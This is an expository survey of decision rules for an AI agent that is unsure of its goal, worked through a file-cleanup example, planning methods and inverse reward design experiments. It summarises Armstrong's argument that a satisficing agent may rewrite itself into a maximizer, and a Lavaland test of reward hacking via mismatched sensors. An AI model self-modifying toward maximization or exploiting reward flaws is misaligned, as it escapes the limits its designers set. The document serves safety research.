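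Reward hypotheses are like futures in this respect if the designers had a definite goal in mind. If they never considered what should happen to the only copy of a contract, there may be no fact about which hypothesis they intended, and the hypotheses would be different ways of completing an unfinished intention. But a user who discovers that the contract is gone will usually have a firm opinion, so the defence will rarely apply.

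### Good enough or best for the most?

A planner could seek robustness without satisficing by using Starr's rule, which picks the option that is *best* under the largest share of the probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad treat each assignment as a voter. Starr's rule is then plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing is approval voting, where each voter supports every option that is good enough.

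Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In one example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40%.

The same thing can happen on the shared drive. When the range is measured in odds, archiving leads pruning by 56% to 44%. Suppose the agent is also offered a slower archive with an extra backup, which returns 4.6, 4.6 and 3 under the three hypotheses. This new option takes most of archiving's votes, leaving pruning with 44%, the slower archive with 40% and the original archive with 16%. Pruning now wins, so adding a safer way to keep files causes the agent to delete them. If each voter instead approves every action with an average return of at least 4, the slower archive wins with 90%, ahead of the original archive with 75% and pruning with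 50%.

Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters even more in planning than in elections, because a planner can divide any policy into endless variants. Approval voting avoids the problem only if what counts as good enough doesn't depend on which options are available. They therefore favour *fixed threshold robust satisficing*, in which an option must reach an absolute level to count as good enough.

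This departs from common practice in robust decision making, where good enough usually means low regret. On the shared drive, archiving passes a regret limit of 5 under all three hypotheses. If the agent could also wipe the whole disk, archiving would pass under only two and tie with reporting. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that regret doesn't capture what makes something a catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect would be catastrophic even if nothing could have prevented it, but then nobody's choice would carry any regret. Supporters of regret answer that leaders want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this less important than avoiding vote-splitting.

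Satisficing has another advantage, which bears on the worry about hidden probabilities. The ranges in which two options are uniquely best never overlap, so comparing their sizes always requires a scale. But the range in which one option is good enough can contain the other's, and then no scale is needed to tell which is larger. At level 4, archiving is good enough wherever pruning is, so robust satisficing favors it whether the designers measure in probabilities or odds.

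Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the case for satisficing is incomplete. They show that approval voting beats plurality voting in one important way, but some other voting method without a threshold might beat both.

### Counting goals

The simplest way to apply a fixed threshold to reward hypotheses is to count the hypotheses under which each action is good enough. For the shared drive, the counts are:

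| Required level | Purge | Prune | Archive | Report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | report |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | prune or archive |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | prune |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | purge |

As with info-gap robustness, a demanding level makes purging the preferred option again. The tie at level 4 shows another weakness, that counting failures ignores their size. Under H3, archiving misses the level by 2 and pruning misses it by 10, but each counts as one failure.

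At every level in this table, the hypotheses that one action satisfies include all those satisfied by any action with a lower count. Dividing a hypothesis into variants therefore can't reverse the order. That is a lucky feature of these numbers. Suppose another agent has two options and a required level of 4:

| Action | H1 | H2 | H3 | Good enough under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all backups | 9 | 1 | −8 | 1 of 3 |
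| Remove duplicate files | 2 | 5 | 5 | **2 of 3** |

The agent removes duplicates. If somebody then splits H1 into three variants with different deadlines, as in the example that changed the most-likely rule's choice, the returns stay within a tenth of a point of the originals. Deleting the backups is now good enough under three of the five hypotheses, and removing duplicates still under two, so the agent deletes the backups.

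Weighting the hypotheses fixes this problem. If each original hypothesis gets a weight of one third and the variants of H1 share its third, removing duplicates wins by 2/3 to 1/3 no matter how finely H1 is divided. This works only because the weight of a hypothesis equals the sum of the weights of its parts. Weights that obey this rule, are never negative and add up to 1 are mathematically probabilities, so the agent is maximizing an expected value in which success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

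The weights don't have to represent likelihoods. If several people share the drive, each hypothesis could be weighted by the share of them who hold that goal. With a single user whose goal is unknown, it's harder to say what the weights would represent, yet the outcome depends on them. If the weights come from the posterior for the shared drive (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) instead of being equal, deleting the backups wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

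The designers could also merge hypotheses under which every available action has nearly the same return. That would combine the three copies of H1 without weights, but someone has to decide how close the returns must be, and a broad family of plausible goals would then count no more than one eccentric goal. A more modest rule prefers one action to another only if the first is good enough under every hypothesis where the second is, and under at least one more. This rule also needs no weights, but it doesn't rank the actions in the backup example, where the agent should probably ask the user.

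### A heuristic for institutions

These difficulties matter less if robust satisficing is only a practical method. David Thorstad argues that it is in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness (what makes a choice right) from a decision procedure (a way of arriving at choices). He classes robust decision making, info-gap theory and scenario planning as procedures, suited to institutions that make high-stakes decisions collectively.

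His case rests on four features that these methods share with other heuristics:

- They ignore some relevant information.
- They draw only some of the conclusions that their information supports.
- They combine the search for options with the choice between them.
- They put much of their effort into building the model.

One of his examples is a project to reinforce London's flood defences for the next century. Climate models can't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so planners risk building a wall too low to protect historic districts or so high that it wastes billions of pounds.

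On this view, planners can accept expected value as the standard for a right choice and still think calculating it is a poor way to meet that standard. A full probabilistic model may cost more than an institution can afford, and extra detail may only fit noise in sparse data. Thorstad also answers the complaint that info-gap is just maximin by arguing that much of what is new in these methods comes before the final choice, in how planners construct models and find options.

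This is a weaker claim than the one Schwartz and colleagues make, and it turns the dispute into a question about results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet observe how policies made this way turn out over a century. An agent that manages files produces results within days, so its designers could test the method. They should pay particular attention to how large any failures are, since Thorstad notes that info-gap analysis doesn't track this.

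### Would a satisficing agent stay one?

AI safety researchers, by contrast, became interested in satisficing because an agent that stops at good enough might never push its goal to an extreme. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this offers little protection. His satisficer needs only to reach a set level of expected utility. If utility counts paperclips and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten.

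Suppose this agent can rewrite itself. For a utility function U, Armstrong argues that, in general,

𝔼[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ 𝔼[U | a satisficer of U exists],

because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is a world where others punish agents for being maximizers. Becoming a maximizer is therefore an acceptable way to reach the level, and it may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

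Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent between all the plans that reach its level. Readers correctly objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its level gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. But it also has no reason not to become one, so whether it does depends on how it breaks ties.

A reader called BruceyB described a case where a satisficer needs to turn itself into a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse it and get 10, which raises her expectation to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would then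 play the game exactly as a maximizer does.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the threshold applies to the expected yield or to each outcome. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of 10, so it satisfies Armstrong's agent. An agent that treats every outcome above 9 as 9 would find the same gamble almost worthless. Armstrong classifies this second agent as a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and expects it to count its paperclips obsessively to make sure they are all there.

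Both versions set a threshold on a single utility function, which helps little if that function is wrong. For example, an agent that is sure of H1 and requires a return of at least 3 can choose any of the four actions on the shared drive, including purging. If it requires a return of at least 3 under *each* of the three hypotheses, its only option is to report.

Another reader raised this possibility, noting that maximizing one quantity could ruin the agent's chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong answered that several thresholds can be combined into one. For two utility functions U₁ and U₂ with levels N₁ and N₂, the agent can satisfice the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂). This is stricter than meeting each level on average. Suppose a plan beats the first level by 2 and misses the second by 1 if a coin lands heads, and does the reverse if it lands tails. The plan beats each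 level by 0.5 on average, but the minimum is always −1.

The reduction means that an agent with many thresholds could also turn into a maximizer. But it would maximize the smallest margin, so in the shared drive example it would be a worst-case agent that only reports file sizes. Such an agent is much less alarming than one that maximizes H1, provided the intended goal is among the hypotheses.

### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

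The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to design agents that don't maximize. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), Heitzig and colleagues describe an agent that tries to make the expected total of some measured quantity equal to a target, rather than at least as high as the target. A satisficer can maximize and still be satisfied, but this agent would usually overshoot its target if it maximized.

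The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each action. It then picks one action that falls at or below the target and one at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After each step, it rescales the target to fit the totals it can still reach.

In Heitzig and colleagues' example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average from a shopping trip. Walking always gets it to the market, where it can buy three or six apples. Public transport gets it there two times in three. The agent can walk and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. Or it can take public transport and aim for an average of 3.75 apples if it arrives, since 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. They prove that the method hits the target exactly, in expectation, if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target was reachable at the start.

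A plan can meet its target and still be unsafe. Heitzig and colleagues warn that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial average temperature could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. In the shared drive example, purging has an average return of exactly 4.0, so an agent aiming for 4 could purge. A target only narrows the choice of plans, and Heitzig and colleagues intend to use separate safety criteria to choose among those that meet it.

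They also plan to let users set limits on several quantities at once, such as at least two apples and one pear for no more than a euro each. The user of the shared drive could similarly set limits on the space freed, the working files removed and the last copies lost. Some sets of limits are impossible to meet. For example, no action on the drive, or random mixture of actions, returns 4 under all three hypotheses, because none returns more than 3 under H3. An agent that first calculates what is reachable could tell the user this before it removes any files.

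## Planning models: scenario discovery and comparisons of decision rules

Planners working on water supplies and climate policy often can't agree on probabilities, and they have built tools for finding where a plan would fail. The best known is robust decision making, whose satisficing version Mogensen and Thorstad examined. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed it for plans that must last decades. One of them, Lempert, says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions (*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, 2025).

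### Starting from the plan

The usual way to use a model is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for that prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend running this analysis backward. The analysts start with a plan, often the current one, and go through four steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about.
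2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for conditions that separate the runs where the plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. They compare ways of fixing the weakness and what each would cost.

The third step often gives people an idea for a better plan, and they go back to the first step. The loop ends when the decision makers settle on a plan they can accept.

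In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, drew up a 25-year plan to raise groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND later tested it in 200 simulated futures, and the agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

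Six quantities were uncertain, but three together explained the failures. Rainfall and snowfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well.

The agency could keep the same early investments but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap passed a set size. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water, which had 25 failures. These counts come from the same model used to find the weakness, so they depend on that model's accuracy.

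RAND's other example depends on what people will choose to do. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a programme that covers insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and how much a future Congress would compensate the uninsured. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. By relying on a single assumption about compensation, they had done roughly what an agent does under the most-likely rule.

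### Peeling a box

Analysts call the third step *scenario discovery*. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set it out in a 2010 article, *Thinking Inside the Box*. The aim is a description of the failures short enough for a committee to discuss, such as "rainfall down by a tenth and imports scarce". Such a description puts limits on a few of the uncertain quantities, which marks out a box in the space of possibilities.

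The most common algorithm for finding the box is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). It starts with a box that contains every run. In the *peeling* stage, it tries cutting a thin slice off each side, keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures inside, and repeats. In the *pasting* stage, it tries putting slices back in case an earlier cut went too far. The online guide Uncertain Futures also describes a *covering* stage, in which the analyst sets aside the runs in the chosen box and searches the rest for another box.

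Analysts judge a box by three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all the failures that fall inside the box.
- Density is the share of the runs inside the box that are failures.
- Interpretability is how easy the box is to explain, which usually means how few limits it has.

A bigger box contains more of the failures but also more of the successes, so there is a trade-off between coverage and density. PRIM produces a sequence of boxes, and a person picks one.

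The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on Bryant and Lempert's data, 882 runs of an energy model with nine uncertain inputs. Of these runs, 89 are cases of interest. If the analyst doesn't intervene, PRIM shrinks the box until every run inside is a case of interest, but by then the box holds only half of the 89 and has limits on six inputs. The analyst instead goes back to an earlier box with four limits and drops the one on the cost of fuel from plant fibre, because it could easily be due to chance.

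The final box has three limits and contains 95 runs, of which 68 are cases of interest, giving a coverage of 76% and a density of 72%. The other 21 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, are scattered among the remaining 787 runs, and PRIM finds no second box that describes them well. Leaving them undescribed may be acceptable in energy planning, but for an agent that can do permanent damage, the failures outside the box need as much attention as those inside it.

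### A box for the shared drive

The same method works when the unknown is the goal. In the shared drive example, suppose every plausible goal values free space equally, but the goals differ in how much they care about two kinds of loss. Let u be the weight on lost files that people are using, and s the weight on lost records that have no other copy. Pruning scores

8 − 2u − 4s.

On this scale, H1 has u = 0 and s = 0, H2 has u = 1 and s = 0, and H3 has u = 1 and s = 3, so pruning returns 8, 6 and −6 respectively, as before. Suppose the designers know only that each weight lies between 0 and 3, and they count a score below 0 as a failure because leaving the drive alone would have been better.

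Pruning fails whenever u + 2s is more than 4. For a given u, this happens for every s above 2 − u/2, which is a stretch of length 1 + u/2. If the designers draw both weights uniformly, the share of failures is

(1/9) ∫₀³ (1 + u/2) du = 5.25/9 ≈ 58%.

If PRIM removes a tenth of the remaining cases at a time, its first seven cuts all remove low values of s, the weight on last copies. Only the eighth removes low values of u, so s matters most.

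| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58% | 100% |
| s above 1 | 83% | 95% |
| s above 1.5 | 94% | 81% |
| s above 2 | 100% | 57% |
| s above 1.5 and u above 1 | 100% | 57% |

The last two boxes score the same, but the one with a single limit is easier to explain. For most purposes, "s above 1.5" looks like the best compromise because it contains four fifths of the failures and few successes.

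The agent or its designers can turn this box into a question for the user. At s = 1.5, losing the records subtracts 6 points, three quarters of the 8 points that the freed space adds. The question is therefore whether losing the only copies of these records would cancel out more than three quarters of the benefit of the extra space. If the user says yes, pruning fails in 94% of the remaining cases, compared with 22% if the user says no.

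Scenario discovery doesn't determine which action to take. If the answer is "yes", pruning is a bad idea, but the agent must still decide whether to archive or only report file sizes. If the answer is "no", the failure rate is 22%, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. If nobody answers, the agent still needs one of the other rules.

The box can also help the agent find a better plan. The agent could prune ordinary files but archive anything that has no other copy. If this plan scores 7 − 2u − s, it fails in 11% of cases instead of 58%, but it scores one point lower when neither kind of loss matters. The remaining failures all have u above 2, so the agent would next ask the user about working files.

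The percentages depend on the range the designers chose. If s could be as high as 6, pruning would fail in 79% of cases. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this problem about measuring how many possibilities a policy satisfies. But the condition for failure, u + 2s above 4, doesn't change with the range, so it is safer to report than the percentage.

That condition is a slanted line, which a box can't follow. Even the largest box that contains only failures misses about 40% of them. Some algorithms can draw slanted boundaries, but when ter Horst and colleagues tested one, a decision tree called HHCART(D), against PRIM and an ordinary decision tree on artificial shapes, it did no better overall. Slanted rules are also harder to explain when they combine many quantities, although "u + 2s above 4" is still simple enough to discuss.

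### A town beside a lake

Much of the work comparing decision rules for planning uses a small model of a town that pollutes a lake. Pollution brings the town economic growth, but if phosphorus in the water passes an unknown threshold, the lake turns cloudy and may never recover.

Let X be this year's phosphorus level, L the pollution that the town adds and b the natural inflow, which averages 0.1. Next year's level is

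0.2X + b + L

if X is below the threshold. Above it, the lake also recycles phosphorus, which adds another 0.25. These figures come from ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise based on a well-known study of the lake. Each unit of pollution is worth 1 to the town, and each year of cloudy water costs it 10.

With steady pollution, a clear lake settles at (0.1 + L)/0.8. If the threshold is 0.9, the town can safely add up to 0.62 a year, before allowing for natural variation. If it is 0.3, the town can add only 0.14. At the lower threshold, a lake that has turned cloudy stays cloudy even if all pollution stops, because it settles at about (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, which is still above 0.3.

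Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem* summarises a 2003 study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock, in which people who maximize expected utility can make a lake collapse periodically because they are unsure of the threshold for collapse.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared expected utility with the precautionary principle and three kinds of robustness: giving up some performance under the best guess to be less sensitive to assumptions, getting good-enough results across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three kinds of robustness favoured similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

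The condition about options matters for AI agents too. If the agent on the shared drive couldn't archive, minimax regret would lead it to report file sizes without freeing any space. The cautious rules are much more useful when someone has supplied a cautious action that still does some of the work.

The course exercise gives a sense of the stakes. The town's best estimate is a threshold of about 0.8. The optimal strategy for that estimate starts by adding 0.31 a year, while a cautious alternative starts at 0.01. Over 100 years, with later years counting for less, the town's total utility is:

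| True threshold | Optimal for the best estimate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

The cautious strategy gives up 8 points if the threshold is high and saves 293 if it is low. Lempert and Collins's first kind of robustness turns this into a statement about confidence. It scores a strategy by

z × (regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret in the worst case),

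where z is the town's trust in its best estimate, and lower scores are better. With the exercise's figures, the town should choose the optimal strategy only if it would bet on its estimate at odds of about 37 to 1. The instructor guessed the cautious strategy from a graph and couldn't fully reproduce the original results, so the exact odds mean little. The lopsidedness is probably more reliable, because it comes from the high cost of a cloudy lake and the fact that the damage can be permanent.

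Under Lempert and Collins's second kind of robustness, regret of up to 12 is acceptable. In the exercise, the cautious strategy meets this standard for every threshold, while the optimal strategy fails it if the threshold is below about 0.6.

The first formula also applies to the shared drive, with the posterior as the best estimate. Pruning has an average regret of 2.1 under the posterior and a worst-case regret of 9, while archiving has 3.4 and 5. The agent should prune only if its designers trust the posterior at odds of better than about 3 to 1. That seems like a lot of trust to place in a posterior that rests mostly on a made-up prior.

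### Climate policy

The climate may also have thresholds. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) adds an abrupt threshold response to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. It compares expected utility with two criteria from finance, "limited degree of confidence" and "safety first", which both give bad outcomes more weight than plain averaging does. McInerney and colleagues call a strategy robust if it gives up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. In their model, the more robust strategies cut emissions more in the near term.

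They also found that reducing uncertainty was worth more under the two cautious criteria. The shared drive example shows how this can happen. The agent that gives equal weight to its average return and its worst 10% scores 3.35 by archiving. If it first learns whether H3 is the intended goal, its average rises to 6.9 and its worst 10% to 3, for a score of 4.95. Learning this is worth 1.6 to this agent and 0.9 to one that considers only its average return. Caution can therefore give an agent more reason to ask, although Neth is right that some cautious agents refuse free information.

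Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used a similar model to compare robust decision making with info-gap analysis. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations on emissions. Both are used to find strategies that aren't sensitive to uncertainty, but they order the analysis differently and treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities differently.

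In a preprint, Hall and colleagues wrote that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarize trade-offs for people to judge. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich objects that info-gap's founder does prescribe ranking options by robustness. He also points out that the study had only four strategies and 2,662 combinations of the uncertain quantities. A computer could check every strategy against every combination, so he sees no reason to search outwards from a best guess.

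Sniedovich is a hostile reviewer, but his second point is hard to answer. It applies equally to an agent with a short list of reward hypotheses, because the agent can check them all. He also complains that he couldn't verify the results, because the rewards came from a computer program and the preprint didn't give the formula behind them.

### Why measures of robustness disagree

"Robust" has had several meanings in these comparisons, and the choice of meaning can determine which policy ranks first. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) draws on a 2018 framework by McPhail and colleagues to explain how the measures differ. Some measures use only a policy's own results, while others, such as regret, compare it with the alternatives. Measures also differ in whether they use every future or only the extreme ones, and in how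 they turn many results into one number, for instance by taking the mean or measuring the spread.

The range of goals from the worked case shows how much this matters. To extend it to the other actions, let purging score 10 − 10u − 20s/3, archiving 5 − s and reporting 3. These formulas match the original table under all three hypotheses. With u and s again uniform between 0 and 3, the measures are:

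| Action | Mean | Lowest | Highest minus lowest | Largest regret | Share at 0 or above | Share at 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | −15 | −40 | 50 | 43 | 8% | 1% |
| Prune | −1 | −10 | 18 | 13 | 42% | **3%** |
| Archive | **3.5** | 2 | 3 | **5** | **100%** | 0% |
| Report | 3 | **3** | **0** | 7 | **100%** | 0% |

Archiving does best on the mean and on regret, while reporting does best on the lowest score and the spread. Spread is a poor guide on its own, because an action that is equally mediocre under every goal has zero spread, the best possible value. The last two columns both measure satisficing, but when the required level rises from 0 to 6, archiving and reporting are no longer best. Pruning is, though it reaches 6 in only 3% of cases.

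The first column also shows that the results depend on the probabilities assigned to the goals. Pruning had the highest average under the original posterior, but weighting the goals equally makes heavy losses much more common and pushes pruning's average below zero. A designer who samples goals uniformly because it seems neutral is therefore making a strong assumption about what people want.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel also studied when planners should start to care about robustness. They compared three methods on the lake problem:

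- The first finds the best policies for one reference future and then tests them on many others.
- The second also searches for the best policies in several futures where the first batch did badly.
- The third searches from the start for policies that do well across a whole set of futures.

Considering robustness earlier in the search produced more robust policies, but they did worse in any single reference future. Policies that adapted to new observations were more robust, but adapting didn't reduce this loss of performance. Bartholomew and Kwakkel regard the second method as a practical compromise, partly because it needs a reasonable amount of computing. The equivalent for an AI system would be to plan for the most likely goal, find the goals under which that plan fails, and plan for those as well. Without these extra plans, the system may have no good cautious action to choose.

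### When the goal is unknown instead of the world

*Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) is probably the planning study closest to the problem of uncertain goals. In its version of the lake problem, people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Lempert and Turner solve the lake problem separately for three worldviews, then judge each set of solutions from the standpoint of the other two. They call the result a utopia–dystopia matrix and use it to look for adaptive strategies that people with any of the worldviews could accept for their own reasons.

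On the shared drive, the matrix would compare purging, pruning and reporting, the best actions under H1, H2 and H3 respectively. Purging returns −20 under H3. Archiving wouldn't appear because it isn't the best action under any of the three. Someone has to notice that every action in the matrix is unattractive from some point of view and look for a compromise. Lempert and Turner leave this step to discussion between the groups.

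In planning models, the worldviews belong to people who can argue with one another. An AI system that is unsure of its instructions usually has one user or a small group of designers, and its hypotheses are guesses about what they want. This difference makes some parts of the planners' method easier to apply and others harder.

One advantage is that people can answer questions about their goals. Nobody could have told the town where its lake's threshold was, but the owner of a shared drive may know at once whether the contracts matter. With scenario discovery, the owner only has to say which side of a cutoff their priorities fall on, rather than give them exact weights.

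Testing a plan can also take less computation than it did in the water study, where each new future required another run of the model. If only the goal is uncertain, and the agent's actions don't depend on any answers it receives, the agent deletes the same files whichever goal is right, so the designers can simulate the clean-up once and score the result under a million different goals.

Learning from experience is much harder for the AI agent than for the planners in these models. The water agency could avoid about three quarters of the failures by measuring supply and demand every five years and changing course when necessary. In the lake model, the town's observations become more precise as the phosphorus approaches the threshold. But an agent that monitors the drive will see the same amount of free space whether the intended goal was H1 or H3. Complaints from the user would be informative,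 but silence is weak evidence because the user may not look for the contract until a dispute years later, when it is too late to restore it.

An adaptive plan for an uncertain goal therefore has to monitor people rather than the drive. The agent could keep deleted files recoverable for a fixed period and ask the user about them before it ends. This resembles the third kind of robustness in the lake study, keeping options open. This approach works only if the user reads the question and the agent doesn't treat a missing reply as consent.

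Failure is also harder to define when the goal itself is uncertain, because each hypothesis about the goal may require a different standard for what is good enough. The water agency could set one cost limit for every future. The worked case avoided the problem by giving every goal the same zero point and the same value for free space, and varying only two weights, u and s. But no values of u and s can express the goal of an owner who wants nobody to touch the drive before an audit, and PRIM can't find failures under goals that the designers left out of the range.

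### Stress tests for AI policies

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, applies this kind of testing to AI, arguing that evaluators should simulate a system's policy many times with randomly drawn states of the world and utility weights. A policy is admissible if the rate at which it breaks a stated constraint and its average loss in the worst cases both stay below set limits. Evaluators then compare only the admissible policies on expected utility. Duffey leaves both limits for institutions to set, and warns that small changes to them can change which policies pass.

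The worked example varies only the world and holds values fixed, so it doesn't yet test uncertainty about values, which matters most when the goal is in doubt. Each run lasts 20 steps, and at every step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad and stay bad. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 a step in normal conditions and a conservative one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 a step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses an additional 10 once, when the bad conditions begin. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

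In 200,000 simulated runs of each policy, the aggressive one broke the constraint 7.8% of the time and the conservative one 2.0%. These rates are easy to check by hand because the conservative policy breaks the constraint only if conditions turn bad at the first step, and the aggressive one breaks it if they turn bad within the first four steps.

As Duffey says, the two policies are nearly equal on average, at 8.75 for the aggressive policy and 8.87 for the conservative one. But the conservative policy is slightly ahead, so an agent that compared only averages would have chosen it too. The example shows that policies with similar averages can carry different risks, but the extra tests don't change the choice here.

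On the shared drive, the agent's choice can depend on how large a chance of a negative return the designers tolerate. Suppose the probabilities are those of the original posterior. If the designers tolerate a 5% chance, purging and pruning are both ruled out, because each has a negative return under H3, which has a probability of 10%, so the agent archives. If they tolerate a 10% chance, all four actions are allowed and the agent prunes, unless the separate limit on losses in the worst cases rules out pruning.

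## Experiments in small simulated worlds with an uncertain reward

AI researchers have built small simulated worlds in which an agent gets evidence about the goal, such as a proxy reward or a demonstration, and then has to act on it. In the planning models, by contrast, analysts drew goals from a range and scored a finished plan against each one. The researchers who run the simulated worlds usually know the intended reward, so they can check both the benefits and the drawbacks of the agent's caution.

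Later work builds on three of these studies: Regan and Boutilier's 2009 work on reward questions, inverse reward design from 2017, and BROIL, a 2020 method that mixes average-case and worst-case planning.

### From a written reward to a posterior

Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written function, or proxy, only as evidence of how the designer wants the agent to behave in training. They assume that the more intended reward an agent earns in training by following a proxy, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy.

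Rewards in their model are weighted sums of features, such as how much grass the agent crosses. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts when the agent pursues the proxy w̃ in training. If the intended weights are w, this behaviour is really worth w · φ̃. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where β is how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so a hypothesis gains nothing by scoring all behaviour highly.

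In the shared drive example, an agent can get evidence against H1 this way, but it can't tell H2 from H3. Suppose the designer tried two proxies on a practice drive where every file had a backup elsewhere, and kept the one that made the agent prune over the one that made it purge. On that drive, purging and pruning are worth 10 and 8 under H1. They are worth 0 and 6 under both H2 and H3, because no record can lose its last copy. With β = 1, a designer with H1 in mind would keep the pruning proxy only 12% of the time, while one with H2 or H3 in mind would almost always keep it.

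| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The agent has learned that the designer probably cares about working files. But H2 is still exactly three times as likely as H3, because nothing on the practice drive could distinguish them.

Calculating Z(w) exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats the designer as having given β demonstrations of the training behaviour and applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

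### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The designer didn't think of lava, so the proxy reward wasn't written to penalize it.

The experiment had four versions:

- **Side effects.** The robot can detect lava, but any weight on lava fits the training behaviour.
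- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree about the terrain in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava detector and gets 50 numbers for each cell. The designer fits the proxy to examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classifier.** A program first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scores the label.

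Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the proxy literally. The results with raw observations were similar to those in the two simpler versions. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the program could mistake lava for the target.

Much of this success depended on the planner, which took the worst case separately at each step, over a sample of rewards from the posterior, and used the robot's training behaviour as the baseline. Taking the worst case at each step matters because few sampled rewards penalize every danger on a route. If a tenth of the samples penalize one danger and a tenth independently penalize another, only one in a hundred penalizes both. The training baseline probably worked because the test map was so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind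 of route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right baseline to vary with the situation.

They chose these settings by comparing planners on the side-effects and reward-hacking versions, then reported results on the same two versions, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. They also didn't test a robot that used the posterior but planned for the average reward, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the inference and how much from the worst-case rule.

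The measure is also incomplete because it counts only whether the robot touches lava. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, and the cautious robot's score does not fall when it avoids a pot of gold.

### Questions that reduce regret

A robot that can't tell lava from gold could ask questions, and Regan and Boutilier had already shown in 2009 how minimax regret can guide the choice of questions. Their agent starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for taking each action in each state. It asks whether one of these rewards is at least the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. The agent can phrase the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble to avoid asking for a number.

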